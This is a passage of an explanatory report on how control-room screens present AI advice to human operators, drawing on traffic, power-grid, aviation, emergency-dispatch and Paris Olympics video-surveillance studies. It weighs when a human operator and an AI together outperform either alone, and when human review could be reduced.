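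In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the agent's reasons did not clearly help anyone. The reasons seemed to harm the performance of people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. This does not fit well with the earlier experiment, in which people who scored high on such a questionnaire noticed more automation failures. A control room should not use these questionnaires to decide which operator gets which screen.

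Results across a wider set of studies are mostly favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments relevant to safety-critical work and found promising effects on situation awareness and performance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the same general pattern, but notes that some studies found no benefit and that in one case transparency made people too ready to agree with the automation. Most of the studies it covers found no increase in decision time.

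### Showing the limits of safe action

An ecological display shows the operator which actions are safe, whether or not an agent recommends them. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out the theory in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), drawing on work with industrial plants. In air traffic control, one such display shows every heading and speed an aircraft could take and shades those that would bring it too close to another aircraft. If an agent recommends a heading in the shaded area, the controller can see the mistake without knowing how the agent chose that heading.

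A version for Canal Street could show the range of safe green times for each junction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the third junction has a 90-second signal cycle, and the side street and pedestrians need at least 30 seconds of it. That leaves at most 60 seconds of green for the eastbound road. With both lanes open, the road needs at least 40 seconds to keep its queue from blocking the previous junction, so any setting from 40 to 60 seconds is safe. If one lane closes, the road can carry only half as many cars per second of green, so it needs at least 80 seconds. No setting is then safe, and the operator has to divert some of the traffic.

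In *Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) tested whether an ecological display helps people notice faulty automated advice. Sixteen participants monitored simulated air traffic and could intervene at any time. The display significantly improved their detection and diagnosis of faults in a complex traffic scenario. This is encouraging for control rooms because the automation was giving advice, whereas much of the earlier research on ecological displays concerned manual control.

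The display is reliable only if its data are accurate and complete. If nobody enters the lane closure, the display will still show 40 to 60 seconds as safe and make a bad plan look safer than it is. Reising and Sanderson made a similar point about industrial plants in *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface* (2004). A city with few road sensors might be better off with a simpler display that marks which values are measured and which are assumed.

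### Stated confidence

An agent's advice can also come with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the advice given with 90% confidence is right. Calibrated estimates that change with conditions could help operators adjust how much they trust an agent when roads flood.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested whether showing a decision aid's changing confidence helps people use it. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first response that didn't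 work.

These participants were professionals working under time pressure, so the results are more relevant to control rooms than those of most experiments with online volunteers. But they had only one aid, which advised them about one hazard. On Canal Street, 90% confidence from the bus-priority agent might mean that the buses will probably save time, while 90% from the signal-control agent might mean that its queue forecast is probably accurate. Showing the two figures side by side would encourage operators to compare them, even though they measure different things.

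An agent's confidence figure also reflects only what the agent has considered. An agent that assumes two lanes are open can be 95% confident in its plan, and it cannot lower that figure when an engineer phones the operator to say one is closed. Showing the assumption on the screen would help the operator more than showing the percentage.

In the DesCartes programme, CNRS@CREATE plans to use software that generates pictures of the probable outcomes of each choice, including their uncertainty. An operator could quickly grasp a picture of a blocked junction, but might also give too much weight to a vivid picture of an unlikely outcome. Such a system would need testing for both effects.

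### Several options with evidence for and against

Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that GridOptions reduces both overreliance and underreliance, because operators use their own expertise to weigh the evidence for and against several plans instead of just accepting or rejecting one.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in TenneT's control room with all eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks. Four completed them all without help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. The operators' trust score averaged 69 out of 100.

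Three of the operators returned for a freer session with realistic tasks. The researchers chose two for their excellent earlier results and the third to check whether familiarity mattered. All three used the tool as its designers expected. They rated its usability at about 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero.

The GridOptions study tested every user of a working tool in their own control room, which few studies of AI advice do. But the tool never gave poor advice during the test, and the zero for workload suggests that the operators were under little pressure. The results show that operators could use GridOptions comfortably, but not whether it reduces overreliance. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing it with less ideal solutions and in more stressful conditions.

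Le, Miller and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), although not with control-room operators. Their software gave people evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Participants who saw only the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than those who received a recommendation, but underreliance rose slightly. Comparing evidence also takes effort, and an operator with three minutes may not be able to do it.

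### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Explanations can make an agent's mistakes harder to catch, even though they are meant to expose them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This is probably because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not examine its content.

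Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that whether explanations reduce overreliance depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. An explanation could reduce overreliance when it made the answer much easier to check. For example, following a highlighted route through a hard maze takes far less effort than solving the maze.

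Their argument suggests a simple rule for when a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* the cost of checking. The operator should check if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a signal plan has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80% of errors, and each error caught saves ten minutes of delay. The expected gain from checking is 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds. If a second of the operator's time counts the same as a second of delay (an invented assumption, like the other figures), the check is worth making if it means looking at a live picture of the third junction for five seconds, but not if it means reading a page of reasons for 90 seconds.

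By this standard, the warning that plan D needs both lanes at junction three is most useful next to the camera picture, where the operator can check it quickly. The operator could not quickly check a message such as "Past data favour plan D".

Maze experiments can't show how often trained operators would check. Operators know more about the task and are accountable for the result, but they have many other things to do. The effect of money in the studies suggests that consequences matter, so volunteers with little at stake may check less than professionals would.

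### Asking for a judgement first

A cognitive forcing design makes people think before they can follow an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 participants chose ingredients for healthier meals. In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. In another, they had to request the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait for it.

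Together, the three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who do not, so in a control room they might be least useful to the operators who most need help.

Asking operators to judge each alert before they see the agent's answer also takes time. If an operator receives 40 alerts an hour and spends 20 seconds judging each one (invented figures), this takes more than 13 minutes of every hour. Asking for a first judgement on only a random tenth of the alerts would take 80 seconds an hour and would still record the judgements a city needs to measure how much operators rely on the agent.

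GridOptions applies a milder version of this idea in normal use. Operators first look at the forecast without any remedy and find the overloaded hours and lines. Only then do they add the proposed plans to the table, so they diagnose the problem before they see a solution. This order may reduce overreliance without an extra step, though nobody has tested it against a version that opens with the recommended plans.

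Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a related idea called "animation", in which the AI prompts the person to reflect or contribute. It is one of four ways they list that an interface could support operators. The others are transparency, exploration of the subject, and "mirroring", in which the AI shows operators patterns in their own decisions. For example, mirroring could show an operator that they reject most bus-priority requests late in a shift. It would probably be more useful in a review after the shift than during an emergency.

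### Seconds, alarms and handovers

Most of these experiments gave people one decision at a time. Control rooms are more demanding, so a design that works in a quiet laboratory may fail there.

When time is short, a direct instruction is quick to follow but harmful if it is wrong. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder tested 27 pilots on 20 simulated approaches with ice forming on the aircraft. One group had no aid, another had a status display of where the ice was, and a third had a display of what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave instructions. Sarter and Schroeder therefore prefer status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

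Time pressure also changes which kinds of AI help are useful, as Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues found with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). People who tended to overrely on the AI also used the kinds of help differently from those who did not. Logic puzzles are very different from traffic control, but the result is a good reason to test a screen at the speed operators will work.

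Alarms often arrive together because one fault causes many others. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Better Alarm Handling* (2000). Adding an explanation to each alarm would have made things worse. In a city, a burst water main could set off separate alarms for low pressure, stopped traffic, late buses and a delayed ambulance. A better screen would group them under "Mill Road, suspected burst main" and let the operator open the details.

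Grouping can also hide new incidents. If a car crashes on Mill Road ten minutes later, the software may add the crash alarm to the burst main event. The screen should therefore mark any alarm that the burst main does not explain, even if it comes from the same street. Limits on how often agents may raise alarms would reduce the number of alarms but would not prevent this kind of mistake.

At a shift change, the screen has to help someone who saw none of the earlier decisions. Patterson, Roth and colleagues observed handovers at a space centre, nuclear plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre for *Handoff Strategies in Settings With High Consequences for Failure* (2004). The strategies they recorded include face-to-face conversations in which the incoming person asks questions. An AI-written summary could support this conversation but would be a poor substitute for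 it, because the incoming operator needs to ask about things the summary leaves out.

For Canal Street, a useful handover screen would list the plan now running, the assumptions that could make it fail if they are wrong, and any agent that is switched off. It should also show who is expected to confirm the lane closure. Otherwise the next operator may assume it has already been confirmed.

### Hypervision and combined screens

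If each agent in a control room had its own window, the operator would have to notice conflicts between the agents. Hypervision, an approach from power-grid research, brings data, tools and tasks together in one interface. Koster and colleagues say it aims to give the right information to the right person at the right time while keeping track of each task.

The prototype for TenneT has two panels above the one that tracks the operator's searches. The top panel is a timeline of expected congestion for the next 48 hours, with overloaded periods in red and nearly overloaded ones in yellow. The middle panel shows the plans the operator has selected, lined up with the periods they are meant to fix. The operator can fold each plan into a single row that still shows how well its steps work.

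A city could use the same layout for Canal Street, with expected blockages at the top and signal plans below. On the shared timeline, the operator could see at a glance that a plan ends before the buses have cleared. Requests from different agents would also appear together, so the operator could see that two agents have requested the same junction at 17:16.

A combined screen can make agents look more alike than they are. If the same green tick marks a plan from the city's own software and a forecast from the bus company's agent, the operator may forget that the bus company has an interest in the result. The screen should show the source of each figure and when several agents are repeating the same sensor reading.

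TenneT's operators have used GridOptions, but Koster and colleagues' prototype is still a proposal. The wider AI4REALNET project has built a single hypervision tool and demonstrated it in electricity, rail and air traffic control. CORDIS reports that the project has defined 12 test scenarios, 62 performance indicators, and methods for assessing trust and workload. Its report, which covers the period to September 2025, gives no results from operators. So far, the demonstrations show that the software can be adapted to railways, but not that it helps railway staff make better decisions.

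NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, has control room engineers evaluate new visualisations against current practice in its *Future Operator Console* project, using measures that include accuracy and time to completion. It expects the new visualisations to make decisions faster and more accurate. Comparing new screens with current ones is a much better test than asking engineers whether they like the new ones, and a city could run the same test using a recording of a busy evening.

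### Two screens for Canal Street

The following two designs are invented, as are their figures. They use the same planning tool but give the operator different amounts of time.

In the first case it is 17:13:40, and the operator has 20 seconds to start a plan for the ambulance. The tool has recalculated its plans to allow for a possible lane closure at the third junction. The screen shows a live picture of that junction and three lines of text:

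- **Plan B, recommended:** ambulance delay 1 minute, or 2 if junction three loses a lane.
- **Plan D:** ambulance delay 1.5 minutes, or 4 if junction three loses a lane.
- **No choice by 17:14:** current plan continues, ambulance delay 5 minutes.

In the second case, it is 17:30 and the ambulance has passed. The operator has until 17:50 to decide how Canal Street should run for the rest of the evening.

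| | 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | One recommended plan and one alternative | Several plans that differ in important ways |
| Reasons | Only the condition that could change the choice | Evidence for and against each plan |
| Uncertainty | Delay with and without the lane closure | Range of results under several forecasts |
| Safe limits | The tool leaves out unsafe plans | The screen shows the safe green times at each junction |
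| Operator's own judgement | Not requested | Recorded before the plans appear |
| Changes to a plan | None | The operator can add a constraint and search again |
| No answer | Countdown, then the current plan continues | Alert to the shift supervisor at 17:40 |

The short screen leaves out most of the reasons because the operator has no time to use them. At about four words a second, the three lines take roughly ten seconds to read, which leaves ten seconds to look at the picture and press a button. As Bhaskara notes, Chen and her colleagues accept that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted result, not the reasoning level.

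The screen keeps one uncertainty because showing uncertainty did the most to help Mercado's students reject wrong advice. It expresses this as two delays instead of a percentage, so the operator does not have to work out what 80% confidence means for the ambulance. It leaves out the time of the water company's call because the age of a report confused people in the RoboLeader experiment. "Lane closure not confirmed" would be clearer than "reported 17:12".

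The screen includes a live picture because the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study did worst when an instruction was wrong. A recommendation on its own would be quicker to read, but the picture gives the operator a chance to see that the lane has already closed. If the camera is broken, the screen should show a fault message instead of the last available image.

With 20 minutes, the operator has time to think first. The long screen opens with a forecast of the evening under the current signal plan and a question about where the operator expects trouble and which street should have priority. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that this question will reduce overreliance and that some operators will dislike it. The city should therefore judge it by the decisions it leads to, and keep it short.

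The plans then appear with evidence for and against each, as in GridOptions. Each piece of evidence links to something the operator can check quickly, such as a camera, a bus location or the safe range of green times. This design follows from the maze experiments, where explanations helped when they made checking easier. The operator can also enter a constraint, such as one closed lane until 20:00, and ask for new plans. When the operator chooses a plan, the interface saves the plan's assumptions and the rejected alternatives for the next shift.

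The two screens should look as similar as possible, with the plans and the camera picture in the same places, because the time available for a decision can suddenly shrink. If another ambulance needs Canal Street at 17:41, the screen should switch to the short version and keep the constraints the operator has already entered. Switching mid-decision could cause mistakes, so a city should test it in a simulator. The tests should also include a wrong recommendation on each screen and measure how often operators catch it before the deadline.

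## Whether operator and AI together outperform either alone

A better screen may help the Canal Street operator catch more bad plans, but the city would not know whether the operator improves on the software. To find out, the city has to measure joint performance, meaning the quality of the decisions that the operator and AI produce together, and choose what to compare it with.

Complementarity means that the operator and AI together do better than either does alone, which is a stricter standard than improving on the operator alone. In a hypothetical case, an operator is right 70% of the time, an AI 85%, and the two together 80%. Together they are ten percentage points more accurate than the operator alone but five points less accurate than the AI alone. A supplier could truthfully advertise the improvement over the operator without mentioning that the AI is more accurate alone.

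If the law or a safety rule requires a person to decide, the useful measure is how much better the operator does with the AI than without it. Otherwise, the city needs to know whether the operator or the AI alone would get better results than the two together.

### Different errors, and a way to choose

As in the 100-alert example, the operator and the AI together outperform either alone only if they are wrong about different cases and someone can tell whose answer to follow when they disagree.

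*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how much the ability to choose matters. Participants classified bird photographs and tried to spot fake hotel reviews using the same interface, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if errors are independent |
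|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column is calculated from the first two on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. For birds, it is 1 − 0.19 × 0.27. On that assumption, the pair gained 9 of a possible 14 points over people alone in the bird task. In the hotel task, the pair could have gained 15 points over the AI alone but instead scored 4 points lower.

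Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. Participants who had to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, which is little better than guessing if half the reviews were fake, so they had almost no basis for overruling the AI.

A city can sometimes avoid having to choose between an operator's answer and the software's by dividing the work beforehand. In Swedish ambulance dispatch, a person sets the priority and the software alerts the crew, so the two never answer the same question.

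### The average loss in 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Participants included doctors, students and online workers. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average human-AI pair would score higher than 74% of people working alone, but only 41% of the results from the better of the two.

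The loss varied with the task and with who was stronger:

| Experiments | *g* against the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People alone were better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI alone was better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

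The gain in creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Approving a signal plan is a decision task. Building a grid plan step by step, as in TenneT's designs, is closer to a creative task, so an operator and AI together may have more to gain there. However, this extrapolates from very different tasks.

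In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. The average therefore reflects one person with one adviser, and is weak evidence about an operator who supervises 67 speed-limit signs. Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference on average. This seems odd, because they changed how people handled bad advice in the experiments, but helpful and harmful effects may have partly cancelled out.

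The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI pair. Researchers identify the better party after seeing the results, whereas a city has to choose in advance. When the operator and the AI are about equally good, chance decides which one scores higher and slightly inflates the score the pair has to beat. This bias would be small where the AI was far ahead, so it probably explains little of the loss in those experiments. More importantly, results varied widely between experiments, so the average cannot predict what will happen in a particular control room.

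### Newer AI and the same gap

Most of the AI in those experiments came before today's generative models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures.

The update found nearly the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The old and new intervals for this loss overlap a good deal, so the update is not evidence that the loss has grown. The new estimate of the loss comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20.

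Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned each a separate part of the task beforehand, which was too few to draw a conclusion. The 2026 result is encouraging for arrangements like the Swedish one, but it is still weak evidence because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

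The same three researchers wrote both reviews, so the second is not an independent check of the first. They checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had another company's model re-examine random samples. Its decisions matched 90% of the original ones at the first screening and 83% after a full reading. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies. Peer review takes time, so many of these studies probably tested models weaker than those on sale in late 2026.

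### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatch provides a rare randomised trial in which professionals did their own jobs. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analysed the audio of emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, who could send an ambulance and talk the caller through resuscitation.

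From September 2018 to December 2019, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert when the model detected a possible cardiac arrest. They then analysed the calls in which a national register confirmed the arrest.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
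| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the model detected 85.0% of arrests across all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The dispatchers' rate is fairly typical, since the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of arrests go unrecognised in the first call. When dispatchers saw an alert, it appeared about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest.

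The gain was small partly because the trial left little room for a larger one. It covered only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so the alerts could add at most 9.5 points. The researchers had planned the number of calls around a difference of ten points. By a standard approximation, their result is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a useful one is still possible.

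Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since about 82% of those randomised to appear on screen were false. They missed 22 arrests despite a correct alert on screen. The tool gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers had to separate true alerts from false ones while talking to the caller. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have given dispatchers more training. They also note that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and then done better on calls without one, which would hide part of the tool's benefit.

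Dispatchers and the model may also have struggled with many of the same calls, perhaps because the caller's words gave little sign of an arrest. Of the 1,110 confirmed arrests in all the processed calls, the model caught about 944 and dispatchers about 860. In the trial, dispatchers recognised 92% of the arrests that the model had flagged. If they recognised the same share of all 944, those would account for all 860 arrests they caught, and they would have caught none of the 166 that the model missed. The trial excluded some kinds of call, so the true overlap is uncertain.

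Dispatchers could have acted on every alert as well as on their own suspicions, without judging which alerts to believe. In the analysed calls, this would have caught all 54 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, including 32 for which the alert was hidden from them. It would also have required 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each additional arrest caught, and increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often those ambulances would have kept another patient waiting.

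### Video alerts at the Paris Games

Around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, France tested software that looked for intrusions, dense crowds, abandoned bags and similar problems in security-camera images from large events. A law of May 2023 allowed the experiment. A person checked each alert and decided whether to send anyone. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, so people could not have watched everything unaided.

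The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), gives the following figures for the Paris metro operator RATP during the Olympics.

| What the software looked for | Correct alerts | False alerts | Useful to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in forbidden areas | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 2 |
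| Dense crowds | 305 | 41 | 1 |

Correct alerts were often useless because the person in the forbidden area had permission to be there, as a maintenance worker would. SNCF had a similar problem with alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics. Of 270 alerts, 168 were false, 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment and other maintenance items, and 21 deserved attention. Across six events, SNCF received 1,552 alerts of all kinds, and staff intervened in response to seven.

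Cannes, which took part with different software, had 37,194 alarms during its film festival. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer on the ground. Results improved later in the year after the city chose better camera positions and raised the thresholds. A weapon alert at the Christmas market led police to an unsharpened katana that someone had won at a stall.

RATP credits the software with 62 interventions, but according to the Comité d'évaluation, staff passed 62 cases to the security control room and only some led to an intervention. The number of interventions understates the benefit if an operator prevented trouble just by checking an alert. Police and volunteers were unusually numerous during the Games and would have noticed many problems without the software.

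The experiment cannot show whether operators and AI together outperform either alone. Nobody tested operators without the software on the same cameras, and the AI's performance alone cannot be scored because the organisations rarely measured what it missed. Measuring that would have required people to watch all of the same footage, or at least a sample. The committee repeatedly asked for sample checks and would have liked staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag on a platform, but only some organisations made occasional checks. RATP also set the threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that the software raised no such alerts during the Olympics.

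Staff mostly liked the system, and five of the six SNCF video operators in an internal survey wanted the trials to continue. The committee judged the system's operational value limited but real. The French Sénat concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the system. The Assemblée nationale has nonetheless examined a bill that would bring the experiment back for the 2030 Winter Games.

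### Missing comparisons in traffic, grid and rail

The traffic and grid trials described earlier each lack at least one of the three measurements (operators alone, AI alone, and both together). Boston compared engineer-approved signal timings with the old ones, but did not run Green Light's suggestions without review. On Interstate 24, researchers compared learned agents with older software, not with operators. The GridOptions test had operators use the tool but did not measure either one alone. The DEFACTO experiments compared agents alone with human-agent teams, but with only three volunteers.

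It is easier to test AI agents against each other than with human operators. CORDIS reports that an AI4REALNET agent trained to imitate good decisions outperformed several agents that had learned by trial and error. This result helps an engineer choose an agent but does not show whether a grid operator would improve the agent's decisions. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real examples of people and AI learning from each other in these industries are still limited.

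A city could test whether its operators and AI perform better together than alone by replaying the same recorded evenings to the operators alone, to the AI alone and to both together. The replays should include events that the AI handles badly, since operators have little to correct on an ordinary evening.

### The case for removing the operator

These results support a serious argument for taking the operator out of some decisions. It runs as follows:

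1. For a growing number of decisions, the AI alone will do better than the operator alone.
2. When the AI is better, operators cannot reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong.
3. Their interventions therefore spoil more good decisions than they correct bad ones.
4. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct and more good decisions to spoil.
5. A city should use whichever arrangement gives the best results.
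6. It should therefore remove the operator from those decisions.

The fourth premise follows from simple arithmetic. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the operator spoils. The operator raises accuracy only if:

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose an operator corrects half of the AI's errors but changes 2% of its correct decisions to wrong ones (invented figures). The operator raises accuracy to 88.4% if the AI alone is right 80% of the time, but lowers it to 97.5% if the AI alone is right 99% of the time. At these rates, the operator lowers accuracy whenever the AI's error rate is below about 4%.

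The second premise is well supported on average, given the loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger, but it need not hold in every case. An operator might be much worse than the AI overall and still recognise one kind of mistake almost every time, such as a plan that sends traffic down a street closed for a market. If the operator intervened only in those cases, *f* could be close to zero.

Cities also often lack the evidence to support the first premise. The organisations in the Paris experiment could not have shown that their software was better than their staff, because they did not know how much the software missed.

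The argument is strongest for decisions that are frequent, easy to measure and easy to reverse. Setting speed limits on Interstate 24 is a good example, although people still write the guard rules there.

### Rare events and average accuracy

The fifth premise leaves "best results" undefined. Average accuracy can be a very misleading measure of them. Only about 0.7% of the Copenhagen calls concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest, so a rule that never suspected one would be right more than 99% of the time. The last column of this table comes from the detection and false-alarm rates that Blomberg and colleagues report.

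| Who or what decides | Arrests recognised | Correct across all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 77.5% | 99.5% |
| Model | 85.0% | 97.3% |
| A rule that never suspects an arrest | 0% | 99.3% |

By average accuracy, the useless rule beats the model. A better measure would weigh a missed arrest against an unnecessary ambulance.

The same weighing can justify keeping an operator who lowers accuracy. When the AI is right 99% of the time, over 10,000 decisions the operator corrects 50 of its 100 errors but spoils 198 good decisions. If each corrected error saves an hour of delay and each spoiled decision adds a minute (again, invented figures), the operator saves 3,000 minutes and adds 198. Before counting wages, the operator would be worth keeping even if they corrected only four of the errors.

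As Bainbridge warned, people who watch reliable automation are often badly prepared for its rare failures. An operator who catches half of the errors in a busy week of testing may catch none after two quiet years. The case for keeping the operator therefore depends on rehearsals with planted faults. Without them, a city does not know *h*, the share of errors its operator catches.

Engineers can also prepare for rare events without relying on an operator. Al-Refai and colleagues describe safety standards that require designers to define the conditions in which a system should work, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. This is sensible when the change is easy to detect, such as the loss of a sensor, but harder when the data still look normal to the software. In Paris, technicians had adjusted the video software in good weather. When heavy rain came at the start of the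 Olympics, the software mistook puddles at the Gare du Nord for abandoned objects, an error that a person looking at the picture could see at once.

### Information the AI does not have

On Canal Street, the operator knows about the possible lane closure, but this information is not available to the agents. Such knowledge can make an operator useful even if the AI is far better at everything else. Mussi and colleagues expect railway staff to judge an AI's proposed schedules partly by context missing from the system.

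Participants in the bird and hotel experiments had no such advantage, because they judged the same picture or review as the AI. To the extent that other laboratory tasks were similar, the average loss in the meta-analyses may overstate the loss in a control room where operators can also get information by telephone and radio.

Some of the information that operators pass on could go directly to the AI. The water company could enter lane closures itself, and RATP could link its maintenance schedule to its cameras. This would often be cheaper and faster than waiting for an operator to relay a message, and it would make the operator less necessary for that decision. But someone first has to foresee that the information will matter, and a link to the water company does not help when the next disruption is a film crew or a protest. Operators are likely to remain useful as long as new kinds of information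 keep arriving by phone, though in some cases they could enter the fact and let the AI choose the plan.

### Conflicts of public values

Some decisions have no correct answer, so performance can't be scored against one. Mussi and colleagues give examples from railways, where planners trade one train's punctuality against another's, and running more trains can make the service less comfortable and less punctual. Deciding how much weight to give the ambulance's time on Canal Street is a similar choice.

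This objection does not justify involving an operator in every decision. If a council sets the weight in advance, the AI can apply it consistently, while a tired operator may not. Operators matter more in conflicts the council never considered, such as when two ambulances need conflicting green lights and one carries a patient for an urgent transplant. Even then, a quick call to the ambulance service might be better than the traffic operator's own judgement.

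Researchers have little evidence on whether people, algorithms or the two together best serve public values. Debnath told ai@cam that he wants to learn whether public value comes from an algorithm or from an algorithm working with people. He also hopes his project will prove the case for keeping people involved. A fair test would have to allow for the possibility that involving people doesn't help. It would also need residents or their representatives to judge the outcomes, because an accuracy score doesn't measure public value.

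### When many decisions fail together

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose 100 junctions each have an agent that is wrong 1% of the time (an invented rate). If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more agents are wrong at once is less than one in ten million. If all the agents use the same faulty map, all 100 may be wrong together 1% of the time, which can stop the city's traffic. Average accuracy is 99% in both cases.

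Shared errors strengthen the case for having somebody outside the system, but not necessarily for having that person approve each plan. An operator who can correct one junction a minute would need 100 minutes to correct 100 junctions. A single control that returns every junction to a fixed timing plan would be far more useful, if the operator realises the agents are wrong. An operator whose screen uses the same map as the agents will probably make the same mistake. An independent source, such as live pictures or a police radio, would make that less likely.

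A second AI could also act as the outside check without losing attention through boredom, but it would add little if it relied on the same data as the first. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET has built software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures and measures how well a system recovers. Running those tests with an operator, with a second AI and with neither would show which of them detects a shared failure and how long recovery takes in each case.
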